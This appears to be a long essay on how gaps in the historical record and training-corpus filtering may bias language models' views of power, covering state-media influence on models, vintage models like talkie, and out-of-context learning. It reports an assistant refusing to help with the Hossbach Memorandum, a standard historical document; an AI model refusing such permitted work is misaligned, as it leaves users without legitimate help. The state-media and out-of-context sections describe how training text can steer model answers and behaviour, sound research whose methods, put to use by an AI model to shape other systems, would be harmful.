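The study does not show that intimidation fails, because its figures suggest that someone who was occasionally frightening but otherwise generous and good at the job might do very well. It is also unclear whether behavior affected power or the reverse, since the researchers measured both at the same time and having power can make people behave worse. The study measured who gained power, not who kept it, and all the participants had attended selective American universities.

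Disagreeable people reached the top about as often as agreeable people did, which leaves plenty of rude and powerful people for others to notice. Anderson and colleagues quote a journalist's worry that readers of a biography of Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, would decide to copy his nastiness. To judge whether nastiness helps, readers would also need to know about equally nasty managers who never got promoted, but publishers seldom commission biographies of those managers.

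### Conquest over centuries

The best argument that force succeeds comes from the history of states. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He considered war central to this change, because rulers who needed armies built the tax offices and bureaucracies that became modern states, and states that could not raise armies tended to lose their independence.

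Peter Turchin and colleagues simulated the spread of large states across Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013). In their model, states compete by war, and this pressure helps spread the customs and institutions that hold large societies together. The simulation accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in where large states appeared. A reader of world history who concludes that conquest shaped the political map is right.

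But a practice can spread even when most of the people who try it lose. If all 500 of Tilly's units had tried to expand by force, at most 25 could still have been independent in 1900. Many did try. A Polish army occupied Moscow in 1610, but by 1795 Poland's neighbors had divided up the whole country. The Swiss gave up on expansion after a heavy defeat in 1515, and Switzerland still exists. Some units disappeared without being conquered. England and Scotland came to share a king in 1603, when the Scottish king inherited the English throne, and their parliaments agreed to a union a century later.

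In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Sixty-six of them ceased to exist, 50 through violence, but hardly any of the violent cases came after 1945. Someone who applied a nineteenth-century success rate for conquest to the present would expect far too many countries to disappear.

Tilly's count also shows how conquest can affect which records get made and kept. The 25 states that remained in 1900 could each pay for national archives, schools and universities, and most had historians who wrote about the nation's rise. Many of the other 475 had become provinces, and national histories often present their pasts as a chapter on how the country came together.

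## How does the written record become a training corpus?

A document in a national archive cannot affect a language model until someone turns it into digital text and puts it where a developer can collect it. The developer's programs then discard most of the collected text, remove copies and set how often each remaining text appears in training. Several of these steps leave poor people, dialect speakers or whole languages underrepresented. No study appears to have checked whether they do the same to accounts of failed attempts to gain power, so the answer has to be inferred from how each step works.

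### From the shelf to the screen

Mass scanning of books began with what libraries already owned. Klein, in *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?*, notes that HathiTrust, a large shared collection of scanned books, reflects the collecting habits of major research libraries, especially a few of them. Such a library probably owns a general's memoirs and a scholar's book about a failed revolt, but not the leaflets the rebels handed out. LAHP's *Noisy Chatbots, Silent Archives, and the Illusion of Interoperability*, the abstract of a talk on digital archives, warns that training on such collections makes already visible material even more visible.

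A scan is a picture, so a program has to convert it into text. These programs work best on clean modern print and worst on handwriting, faded ink and old typefaces. This favors books over letters and diaries, but it doesn't clearly favor winners. A king's handwritten orders are as hard for a program to read as his prisoners' letters, although editors have probably printed more of the king's writing.

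*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models with their training data, handled scanned and digital documents. The institute collected 238 million PDF files, starting from academic sites, and kept 108 million. It dropped files that were in languages other than English, that its text-recognition program often failed to read, or that were mostly tables. It also removed documents with sensitive personal details, unless they were of a type meant for the public. That rule protects privacy, but it could exclude a striker's letters about a failed strike while keeping the company's published history.

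Most private papers never reach this stage. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), the historian Jordan Sand describes the diary of a Japanese schoolgirl, which her family printed privately in 2019 and which is not online. In August 1944 she read about mass suicides by Japanese civilians on the island of Saipan, and hoped to be no weaker than the women who had died there. Sand asked three chatbots what the girl had written about Saipan. DeepSeek had no record of this. ChatGPT made up quotations. Gemini Pro's answer placed her on the island, opened her diary with a line from a soldier's widely quoted diary, and described her losing faith in the war. This was an informal test with one diary, but it shows how chatbots can fill gaps left by obscure sources with material from famous ones, which here made the war look more futile than the girl had thought it was.

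### Copyright and the open web

Some early developers paid little attention to copyright. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) describes Books3, a collection that seems to come from a file-sharing archive of copyrighted e-books. The most common authors in Books3 were British and American, especially writers of romances, mysteries and children's books.

A developer can avoid copyright restrictions by using books whose copyright has expired, which in the United States means those published before 1931. These books could mislead a model about empires even if they left out no failures. For example, a history from 1910 describes European empires that had conquered much of the world and had not yet lost it.

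Most training text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied more than 300 billion pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the most common sites in Common Crawl include Blogspot, Wikipedia, eBay and Fandom, which hosts encyclopedias about fictional worlds. Common Crawl does not collect pages that require a login, so it misses a lot of social media.

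The crawl also covers open sites unevenly. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) searched it for Goodreads reviews of 14,873 books. The crawl contained about 132,000 of the 16.1 million reviews, or 0.82 percent. It had more than 5 percent of the reviews for a third of the books and less than 0.1 percent for an eighth.

Website owners can also ask crawlers to stay away. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that more than 20 percent of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, a widely used set of educational web pages, came from sites that were blocking Common Crawl by August 2025. This would matter most for the claim about winners' texts if independent newspapers blocked crawlers more often than state media did, because state media's scripted reports would then make up more of the news in later corpora.

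### Which languages get through

For the web part of its corpus, the Allen Institute started with 252.6 billion documents and used about one in eighty of them.

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Collected from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After removing spam, adult sites, badly formed pages and pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near copies | 9.8 billion |
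| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in the final mix | 3.15 billion |

Programs that detect English make more mistakes on pages from some regions than from others. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. One language detector removed pages from East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, and others were in English but contained many local names.

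Many languages have little text online apart from scripture. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70 percent of them, more than half the documents come from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects, mostly from Bible sites. For these languages, accounts of the usurpers in the books of Kings and of Joshua's conquest of Canaan may make up a large share of what the corpus contains about political violence.

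Among 30 of the larger languages in FineWeb2, *TokEval* (2026) puts Russian at 32.9 percent of the text and Chinese at 11.8 percent. These shares are measured in bytes, which inflates the Russian figure compared with languages in the Latin alphabet, because a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and most Latin letters take one. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) found even larger differences between world regions, with more than a hundred times as much text on cultural topics for some regions as for others.

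Some developers fill the gaps with translated text. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) offers 4.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) in 36 languages, all translated from the same 155 million English documents. If those documents overstate how often force succeeds, the translations repeat the error in all 36 languages.

### Removing copies

Copying helped medieval texts survive, but developers of modern training corpora try to keep only one copy of each document. Exact copies made up 67 percent of the documents in the Allen Institute's web collection before duplicates were removed.

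Removing duplicate texts could reduce a bias toward winners, depending on how people repeat the winners' stories. In the earlier example, one in five attempts to seize a throne succeeds, each success leaves fifty texts and each failure leaves five, so 71 percent of the texts are about successes. If forty of the fifty texts were exact copies of the other ten, because newspapers reprinted the new king's proclamation, removing the copies would leave ten texts for each success and five for each failure. The share about successes would fall to 33 percent. If fifty historians each told the story in their own words, there would be no copies to remove and the share would stay at 71 percent.

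### The filter for GPT-3

When OpenAI built the corpus for its 2020 model GPT-3, it used a filter to judge the quality of web pages. The filter favored pages that resembled books, Wikipedia, or articles that Reddit users had recommended. Gururangan and colleagues built a copy of the filter from OpenAI's description and tested it on articles from US high-school newspapers. The copy gave each article a probability of being high quality.

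Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores, but each effect was small. Scores rose by one percentage point with a doubling of local home values or a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a college degree. Across the 968 schools compared, all the features together explained only 14 percent of the variation in scores.

Subject and style had larger effects. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using words like "I" or "you" subtracted 5. If accounts of coups followed this pattern, a 2,000-word article about a colonel who took power would score about 23 points higher than a 500-word first-person recollection by someone who had joined a failed plot. But newspapers also publish long articles about failed coups, and those would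 score just as high as articles about successful ones.

High scores had little to do with accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference between the scores of reliable and unreliable news sites.

The Wikipedia articles used as examples of quality give a lot of space to people who held power. Of the ten people whom English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents, two are major figures in Christianity and one is Queen Victoria. The presidents gained office under a constitution and Victoria inherited the throne, so an encyclopedia can focus on powerful people without focusing on those who took power by force.

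### What newer tests found

Later research found that filters favor the powerful in some ways but not others. Lucy and colleagues expected filters to keep more pages by organizations, which can afford editors, but nearly all of them kept more pages by individuals. They also found no significant link between the scores of a country's pages and the size of its economy. Pages by people in prestigious occupations scored slightly higher. When a filter built from the pages that Wikipedia cites kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, it kept 30 percent of pages by mayors and the same share of pages by historians. The same filter was especially likely to give its lowest scores to pages by quilters.

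Dialect has a more consistent effect. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) compared pages in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with pages in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of 16 filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, so a filter that treats formal writing as the standard does not always work against informal writing. The program that identified the dialect was unreliable, though. Native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the pages they checked.

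Filters for offensive language can remove descriptions of harm along with the abuse. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four such filters on sentences from Common Crawl. One was a list of sexual words that developers had used to clean an earlier corpus. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, this list flagged 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 percent of those mentioning people who are not transgender. Two students who reviewed a sample would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters flagged.

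A survivor's account of wartime rape may well contain a word on a filter's blocklist, while a general's memoir of the same campaign probably does not. Removing the survivor's account would make conquest look less cruel without changing how often it appears to succeed. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters leave most toxic text in place, so they don't have the same effect.

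Developers now often use different standards of quality. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu was trained on a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. The Allen Institute's newest filter selects pages that resemble chatbot conversations or plain-language explanations from Reddit.

Style still affects how pages score under these standards. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and about 5 to 7 percent of the pages, depending on the filter, went from rejected to accepted. The FineWeb-Edu filter also gave science higher scores than most other subjects.

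A textbook chapter about a war should therefore pass such a filter more easily than a soldier's blog. Since textbooks cover defeats as well as victories, the filter probably changes whose accounts reach the corpus more than it changes the recorded success rate. Researchers could easily test this by running the public FineWeb-Edu filter on matched accounts of successful and failed coups and comparing the scores.

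### Deciding how much each text counts

Many developers once used filters only to accept or reject pages. The Allen Institute also repeats the highest-scoring web pages in its corpus, which is called upsampling. In an example it gives, the institute removes the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages and includes the highest-scoring 5 percent seven times each. Any difference in scores between accounts of victory and accounts of defeat would have a larger effect under this system than under a simple cutoff.

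The developers also chose how much text to take from each subject. They trained many small models on different mixes and used their test scores to predict which mix would score best. The tests emphasized science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and the resulting mix contained far more science and software than the web does.

The share of history in a training corpus depends on which tests the developer cares about. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) found that the best mix for a test of exam questions added the most text about science, followed by history and health. The best mix for a test of everyday common sense added text about hobbies and fashion.

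Weights can also change by accident. In the *TokEval* training data, a program picked whole documents in proportion to each language's share of characters. Russian documents were long, so Russian grew from about a third of the text in the 30 languages to more than half.

### What current corpora contain

The Allen Institute's main training mix, Dolma 3, has 5.93 trillion tokens and is almost entirely in English.

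| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Research papers with their formulas preserved | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

*SwaFlow* (2026) counted the mix again with a different method of dividing text into tokens and got 6.35 trillion. A shorter second stage of training used another 100 billion tokens, many of them written or rewritten by language models. In one part, a model turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, which keeps facts but loses most of what people said about their own lives.

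Web pages also dominate other open corpora. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives their share as 79.8 percent for the model SmolLM3 and 92.6 percent for Marin.

Outsiders know much less about the leading commercial models. Deas and colleagues could not examine the corpora behind OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 because the companies had not released them. Some developers disclose part of their data. About 70 percent of the corpus for *Motif 3* (2026), for example, came from collections that NVIDIA had published, but the report does not fully list the rest. Without the sources, filters and weights, nobody outside a company can tell how much history its model learned from or whose history it was.

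### Ordinary people and old books

Many more ordinary people have left writing on the web than in any earlier archive. Colonel Sans Souci has a single entry in General Rochambeau's papers. By contrast, of the 10.3 million websites that Lucy and colleagues studied, about 2.6 million belonged to individuals, including teachers and mechanics. People also write on sites they don't own. When Wettig and colleagues sorted a cleaned sample of Common Crawl into 24 types of page, one type combined comment sections and discussion forums.

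This writing also covers kinds of domination that chronicles and police files miss. Someone who gave in to a blackmailer or a violent partner and never told the police can describe it anonymously on a forum, which leaves a record of a threat that worked. The corpus still lacks accounts from people whom threats have permanently silenced and from those who confide only in private groups that crawlers can't enter.

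Old histories make up very little of a modern corpus. Thucydides' history is about 200,000 words in English, or roughly 270,000 tokens, so one copy would be about one part in 22 million of Dolma 3. Even 10,000 works of that length would make up only about as much of the mix as Wikipedia. Vintage language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, are an exception.

A small share of the corpus can still determine a model's predictions about a particular subject. Cooking blogs and computer code contain almost nothing about coups, so a model's estimate of how often coups succeed depends mainly on the passages that discuss them. Passages about recent coups include a lot of news and political science, much of it about failed attempts. Nearly all passages about usurpers in ancient Rome derive from the few surviving Roman and Greek histories, no matter how many websites have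 retold the stories.

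## Do models take on the outlook of the powerful?

If a corpus contains little text about a government, the government itself may have written much of that text. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies of how this affects what models write. The studies are the best evidence so far that people in power can change a model's answers by controlling the press.

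### Scripted news in training data

China's Publicity Department, a Communist Party body that supervises the press, sends newspapers scripts to print as news. Waight and colleagues took 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They compared both collections with the nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl.

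A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86 percent of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did. Most matching documents shared only some passages with the state's text.

About 3.1 million documents matched. That is 1.64 percent of the total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was higher among documents that named political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 percent depending on the name. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

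To find out whether commercial models had also been trained on such text, Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorized. They collected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word. They did no better on phrases common in the rest of the Chinese corpus, which suggests that their training data included a lot of state text.

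### Training a model on scripted news

The researchers then experimented with the training text of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Its original training data contained very little Chinese. They continued pretraining separate versions of the model, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and ordinary web pages. They then gave every version the same post-training in English.

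They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics. For each question, GPT-4o compared its answer with that of a version trained on no extra Chinese text and chose the one more favorable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose each version's answer about half the time. It chose the answer from the version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles almost 80 percent of the time. Training on the other two sets of documents also made answers more favorable, but by less, so training on Chinese text or Chinese news cannot account for the whole effect.

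One question was whether China is an autocracy. The version trained without extra Chinese text and the version with 64,000 ordinary web pages added to its training both answered that it is. The version with 64,000 scripted articles added instead answered that China is a democracy.

The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers became more favorable, not by how much. A slightly warmer description of a minister counts the same as a complete reversal on whether China is an autocracy. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect of state news in ordinary training. Text seen late in training tends to influence a model more, and this model's pretraining ended with thousands of scripted articles in a row, with little earlier Chinese text to offset their influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the text matters and don't claim to have imitated commercial training. They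 repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1.

A government can shape the record by adding favorable text or deleting unfavorable text. Deletion is closer to survivorship bias, because removing reports of failed policies leaves a smaller share of failures on record. The experiment tested only the addition of text. It also can't separate the effect of the scripted articles' praise for the government from the effect of their selection of events. If the articles mostly reported successful policies, the model may have learned to overestimate how often the government's policies work, but it may equally have learned to use flattering words.

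### Asking the same question in two languages

A model that answers in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese text. If state news affects commercial models, their answers about China should therefore be more favorable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, translated the answers to hide their original language, and had nine research assistants choose the more favorable answer in each pair. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75 percent of the time for questions about China and 53 percent of the time for questions about other subjects.

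In a larger test with AI judges, the more capable model from each company showed a wider gap. The judges preferred the Chinese answer 69 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88 percent for Claude Opus. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the figures were 73 and 84 percent. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea when answering in Chinese. The gap remained for questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

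The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its main language, so the country's own media likely supply much of the training text in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language, using 4,941 questions in all. The weaker a country's media freedom, the more the answers in its own language tended to favor its government. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the national language were about as favorable as those in English, or slightly more critical.

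Unusually hostile English-language reporting on authoritarian governments could produce the same pattern without any influence from state media. To check this, the researchers used Spanish and Chinese as the comparison languages instead of English, and the pattern largely held. The pattern disappeared when they asked about the United States and China in the 37 languages, so the models were not simply more positive about every government in those languages.

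On a companion website, Waight and colleagues use models that were new in 2026 to repeat the tests of memorized phrases, the comparison of Chinese with English, and the 37-country study.

### Which of the results are causal?

An experiment shows causes only for the thing that the researchers changed.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Search of an open corpus | Nothing | State text is in data that developers use |
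| Memorized phrases | Nothing in the models | Commercial models have probably read state text |
| Further pretraining | The training text | State text can make a model's answers more favorable |
| Researchers' questions in Chinese and English | The language of the question | The language affects the answer |
| Real users' questions in Chinese and English | The language of the question | The same is true of questions people ask |
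| Audit of 37 countries | The language of the question | The language gap is larger where media freedom is weaker |

Only the pretraining experiment shows that state-written text causes more favorable answers, and it shows this only for small open models. The comparisons of Chinese and English show that language matters, but the two languages differ in many ways besides the amount of state news. People who write in Chinese without following a state script may think better of their government than people who write in English do, or may be afraid to criticize it. The 37-country study shows only a correlation, since researchers can't assign countries a level of media freedom.

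Waight and colleagues don't regard any of the six studies as decisive, but they argue that the influence of state media best explains all six together. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but the studies give no estimate of how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from state news.

Institutions can also influence models without force. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language few others write in. A smaller study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries suggests that public health agencies influence models too. Authoritarian governments have an advantage because they can silence competing accounts and can afford to give their news away. Many independent newspapers charge readers, and some are suing to keep their articles out of training data.

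Governments can also influence models more directly, through the companies that make them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favorable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 percent of the questions. That comparison can't separate the effect of Chinese training text from the effect of the rules that Chinese developers have to follow.

### Models that have read nothing recent

State news is a small part of a modern model's training data, whereas a vintage language model is trained only on older texts. Those texts include no modern histories that criticize the empires of the nineteenth century, and no memoirs by people who later won independence from them. If old books portray conquest flatteringly, such a model's output should show this clearly.

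The largest vintage model in general use is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present the model as a conversation partner with no knowledge of the modern world, and hope that studying such models will help people understand AI in general. They measured how surprising later events reported in the *New York Times* were to talkie.

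Duvenaud explained on a podcast that the team chose 1930 because they wanted to make everything public, and it was the most recent year with almost no copyright trouble. They used older recognition programs to turn scans into text, because newer ones based on language models can insert modern facts. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, notes that the team taught the model to chat with questions and answers taken from reference works of the period, including etiquette manuals and guides to writing letters.

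Talkie is less firmly fixed in 1930 than its name suggests. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, by a historian who tested talkie before its release, reports that when 100 copies were asked what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. One answer named James Buchanan as president and Abraham Lincoln as his expected successor. Talkie also has some information from after 1930. *A Language Model from 1913*, by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), reports that it correctly identifies the US president in 1936.

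Luo and colleagues made their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, whose training text stops in 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trains a model on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) trains one on classical Chinese. The cutoff date affects what a model can learn about conquest. The Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires had all collapsed by 1930, and talkie's corpus probably contains a lot about this. TypewriterLM's corpus should contain nothing about it, and a corpus that stops in 1840 does not cover China's defeat in the First Opium War.

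A vintage model is only a rough natural experiment, because changing the date of the text changes many other things. Talkie's makers also trained a second model on modern web text, with the same design and training budget. The two models' training texts differ in which empires had fallen when they were written, but also in the kinds of writing, the writers' moral views and the number of scanning errors. Even if talkie did describe empires as secure, the reason could be the age of its books rather than failures missing from the record.

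### Whose views does talkie have?

Talkie's most detailed critics are Polay, Farr and Jack, three doctoral students who work on AI and historical archives. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, they object that white, male and elite writers probably dominate talkie's corpus, and that talkie presents these writers' opinions as those of 1930. In one of their tests, talkie refused to let a Black professor teach its child. In another, it described women as intellectually inferior to men.

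They blame the team's reliance on text that was easy to get. Hardly any of the material historians use to reconstruct the lives of enslaved and Indigenous people is in a form a model can read. Farr met Levine and Radford five months before the release and asked what the corpus would leave out. Polay and colleagues report that the two men showed little interest and considered the question outside the project's scope at that stage.

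Talkie's makers have said they didn't want to bias the model by training it to avoid offensive answers. Polay and colleagues reply that choosing the texts had already biased it. After the release, Talkie's makers added a program that hides answers it classifies as inappropriate until the user asks to see them. The critics would prefer a warning that the answers represent a narrow group.

They could not check the makeup of the corpus, because the team has not released it. Luo and colleagues' breakdown of TypewriterLM's corpus supports the criticism for that model. Digitized books from Harvard's library make up 97.7 percent of it. Records of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, where poor people often testified, make up 0.07 percent, and debates in the British Parliament make up about five times that share. One version of the examples used to teach TypewriterLM to hold a conversation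 includes 15 dialogues from those debates, in which the assistant's lines are the actual words of members of Parliament.

Talkie's description of itself is consistent with this. Res Obscura asked 70 copies of the model about their profession, age and home, and most of the answers described men, many of them in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman.

Some of the prejudices in old text came from people who did not rule a state. Poland had no independent state for most of the nineteenth century, yet the model in *Wieszcz-XIX* learned hostility toward Jews from Polish writing of that period. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small version wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the time. A larger version invented population statistics. These are single examples in reply to a leading phrase, and a neutral opening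 produced a birth notice. Galicia is also an imperfect example of writing by the powerless, because Polish landowners and officials largely ran the province under Austrian rule and held power over their neighbors.

### Tests on morals, empire and war

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic comparison of talkie's moral views with a modern model's. The researchers had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete sentences on 12 disputed practices, such as abortion, the death penalty, married women's paid work and marriage between people of different races. The models took opposite sides on ten of them. The researchers had chosen practices on which opinion had probably changed, and they made GPT-5.5 pick a side because it had avoided doing so in 94 of 300 trial answers. Empire and war were not among the 12 subjects.

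They also compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest Gallup polls on eight of the subjects, taken between 1936 and 1969. The verdicts matched the majority view on five. This is weak evidence against the idea that only a narrow elite held those views, since the polls came later and the early ones underrepresented women, Black southerners and the poor.

People may still treat such a model as evidence of what people in the past believed. Yakura and colleagues had 240 participants talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgments. Those who talked to talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good from 5.5 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Those who talked to GPT-5.5 hardly changed theirs. The researchers warn that talkie extrapolates from what people wrote and preserved, and can't replace a sample of people from 1930.

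*Chronologic*, a benchmark by Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), has 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. One question about colonial rule asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The correct answer is the one that the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have given in 1922. Basu credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from a government commission of 1882, which credited Macaulay. A model that had learned only the rulers' account would choose the commission's answer.

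Underwood and colleagues measured how often each model gave the highest probability to a correct answer. The table compares talkie with its twin trained on web text.

| Task | Talkie | Web-trained twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing from a given social position | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Talkie did better on all three, but when the task was to write as a particular kind of person, it gave the highest probability to a wrong answer about three quarters of the time. When the models wrote freely instead of rating fixed answers, commercial models did better than the vintage ones. The scores combine all subjects, so they can't show whether talkie tends to favor an official's view of India over a nationalist's.

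The evidence on war is mostly anecdotal. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who describe their workshop on such models in *History LLMs*, also helped make Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training data stop at different dates between 1913 and 1946. According to a passage from the project's web page, quoted in the online discussion *On what data is it trained?*, the 1913 model answers questions about the greatest dangers to peace by naming tensions in the Balkans or Austrian and German ambitions. These answers are about who might start a war, so they don't show whether the model would predict victory for that side.

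A family of models trained on text up to different dates could answer that question. Someone could ask Ranke models with cutoffs before and after each of Germany's two defeats how likely a war of conquest is to succeed, and see whether their estimates fall. Yakura and colleagues propose continuing talkie's training toward 1950 in two versions, one with text about the Second World War and one without. Nearly all writing from those years refers to the war, so they would have to write a substitute record for the second version. Comparing the two would show what a model learns from one enormous failed attempt at conquest.

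The method that Luo and colleagues used to check their model's dates could also measure its beliefs about force. They gave it descriptions of 2,344 historical events and calculated how surprising it found each one:

surprise per byte = −ln(*P*) / (ln 2 × length in bytes),

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the whole description. Events after 1913 surprised it more. Suppose a researcher instead gave a model the opening of a story about a coup, followed by one of two endings, in which the plotters either keep power or lose it. If the total surprise is 20 bits for the first ending and 22 bits for the second, the model considers success 2², or four, times as likely as failure. The researcher would need many stories and many wordings, because a model can also find an ending surprising for its style. No such test of a vintage model appears to have been published.

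### Training data as an archive

Modern models are trained on far more varied text than talkie was, but they may still give one tradition's view by default. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026), a historian at the University of Leeds, argues that training data is an archive, shaped by decisions about what was worth recording, what could be scanned and which institutions seemed credible. Waddington thinks these decisions were overwhelmingly Western and English-speaking, and that AI models reproduce the resulting gaps in fluent prose that gives no sign anything is missing.

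In June 2025, Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four gave detailed answers, but none mentioned Indigenous methods, which mainstream environmental research describes at length. A newer model also left them out in March 2026. When Waddington asked why, the models apologized and supplied the missing material without explaining the omission. When challenged again, one attributed it to a conventional Western framework.

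This was an informal test of one question, and Waddington warns that a model's explanation of its own failures is no more reliable than its other answers. But it does show that a model can leave out something its training data covered. The models could describe Indigenous forestry when someone asked about it. Similarly, a model might be able to describe hundreds of failed coups and still leave them out when a user asks how leaders have gained power. In that case, adding more failures to its training data would do little to help.

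Post-training can also create gaps in what a model will discuss. Waddington gave one assistant a link to the Hossbach Memorandum, the record of a 1937 meeting at which Hitler told his commanders about his plans for expansion by force. The assistant replied that it did not have the capacity to help. The document was evidence in a famous trial and is a standard text for history students, so it had survived every earlier stage of selection. A user who relies on such an assistant could still miss this part of the background to a failed conquest.

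### Does approving of a ruler mean believing in force?

Waight and colleagues measured whether models speak well of governments. Nothing in their tests asked whether the models believe that domination works.

Scripted news might make domination look less successful. The output of the Llama version trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied that China is an autocracy and called it a democracy. A model that consistently treated China as a democracy would not classify the Communist Party's long rule as successful domination. But state news that describes a crackdown as the restoration of order could teach a model that force works, while giving force a more respectable name. The published results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

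Two of talkie's answers to Yakura and colleagues show the difference within a single model. It called the death penalty for murder justifiable because the crime is so dreadful. That judgment is about what murderers deserve, so it would stand even if executions prevented no murders. Talkie also called hitting a misbehaving child justifiable, "because it prevents him from doing worse." This approval depends on a belief that force works. That belief was unstable, because talkie gave opposing answers when the researchers repeated the question.

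Researchers could separate approval from belief by asking the retrained versions of Llama for probabilities. They could describe the start of a protest, a coup or an armed uprising in an invented country, ask how likely it is to succeed, and compare the answers with the original model's and with how often real attempts succeed. Using invented countries would keep the model's opinion of China from affecting its estimates. If scripted news changed the model's praise for the government but not these probabilities, the model would have acquired the state's sympathies without any new belief about force.

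## Can text read in training change a model's values and conduct?

Training on scripted news changed how a model described a government. For winners' texts to make a model more domineering, training on accounts of other people would have to change the model's own behavior. Experiments since 2023 have shown that training on descriptions of AI systems can change how a model behaves. No published experiment appears to have tested whether accounts of human conquerors can do the same.

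### Turning a statement into behavior

Suppose a model's training text includes the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", but no example of Pangolin answering anything. A user tells the model that it is Pangolin and asks in English about the weather. If the model replies in German, it is acting on a statement it read in training. Researchers call this out-of-context learning, or out-of-context reasoning, because the model uses a fact that appears nowhere in the conversation.

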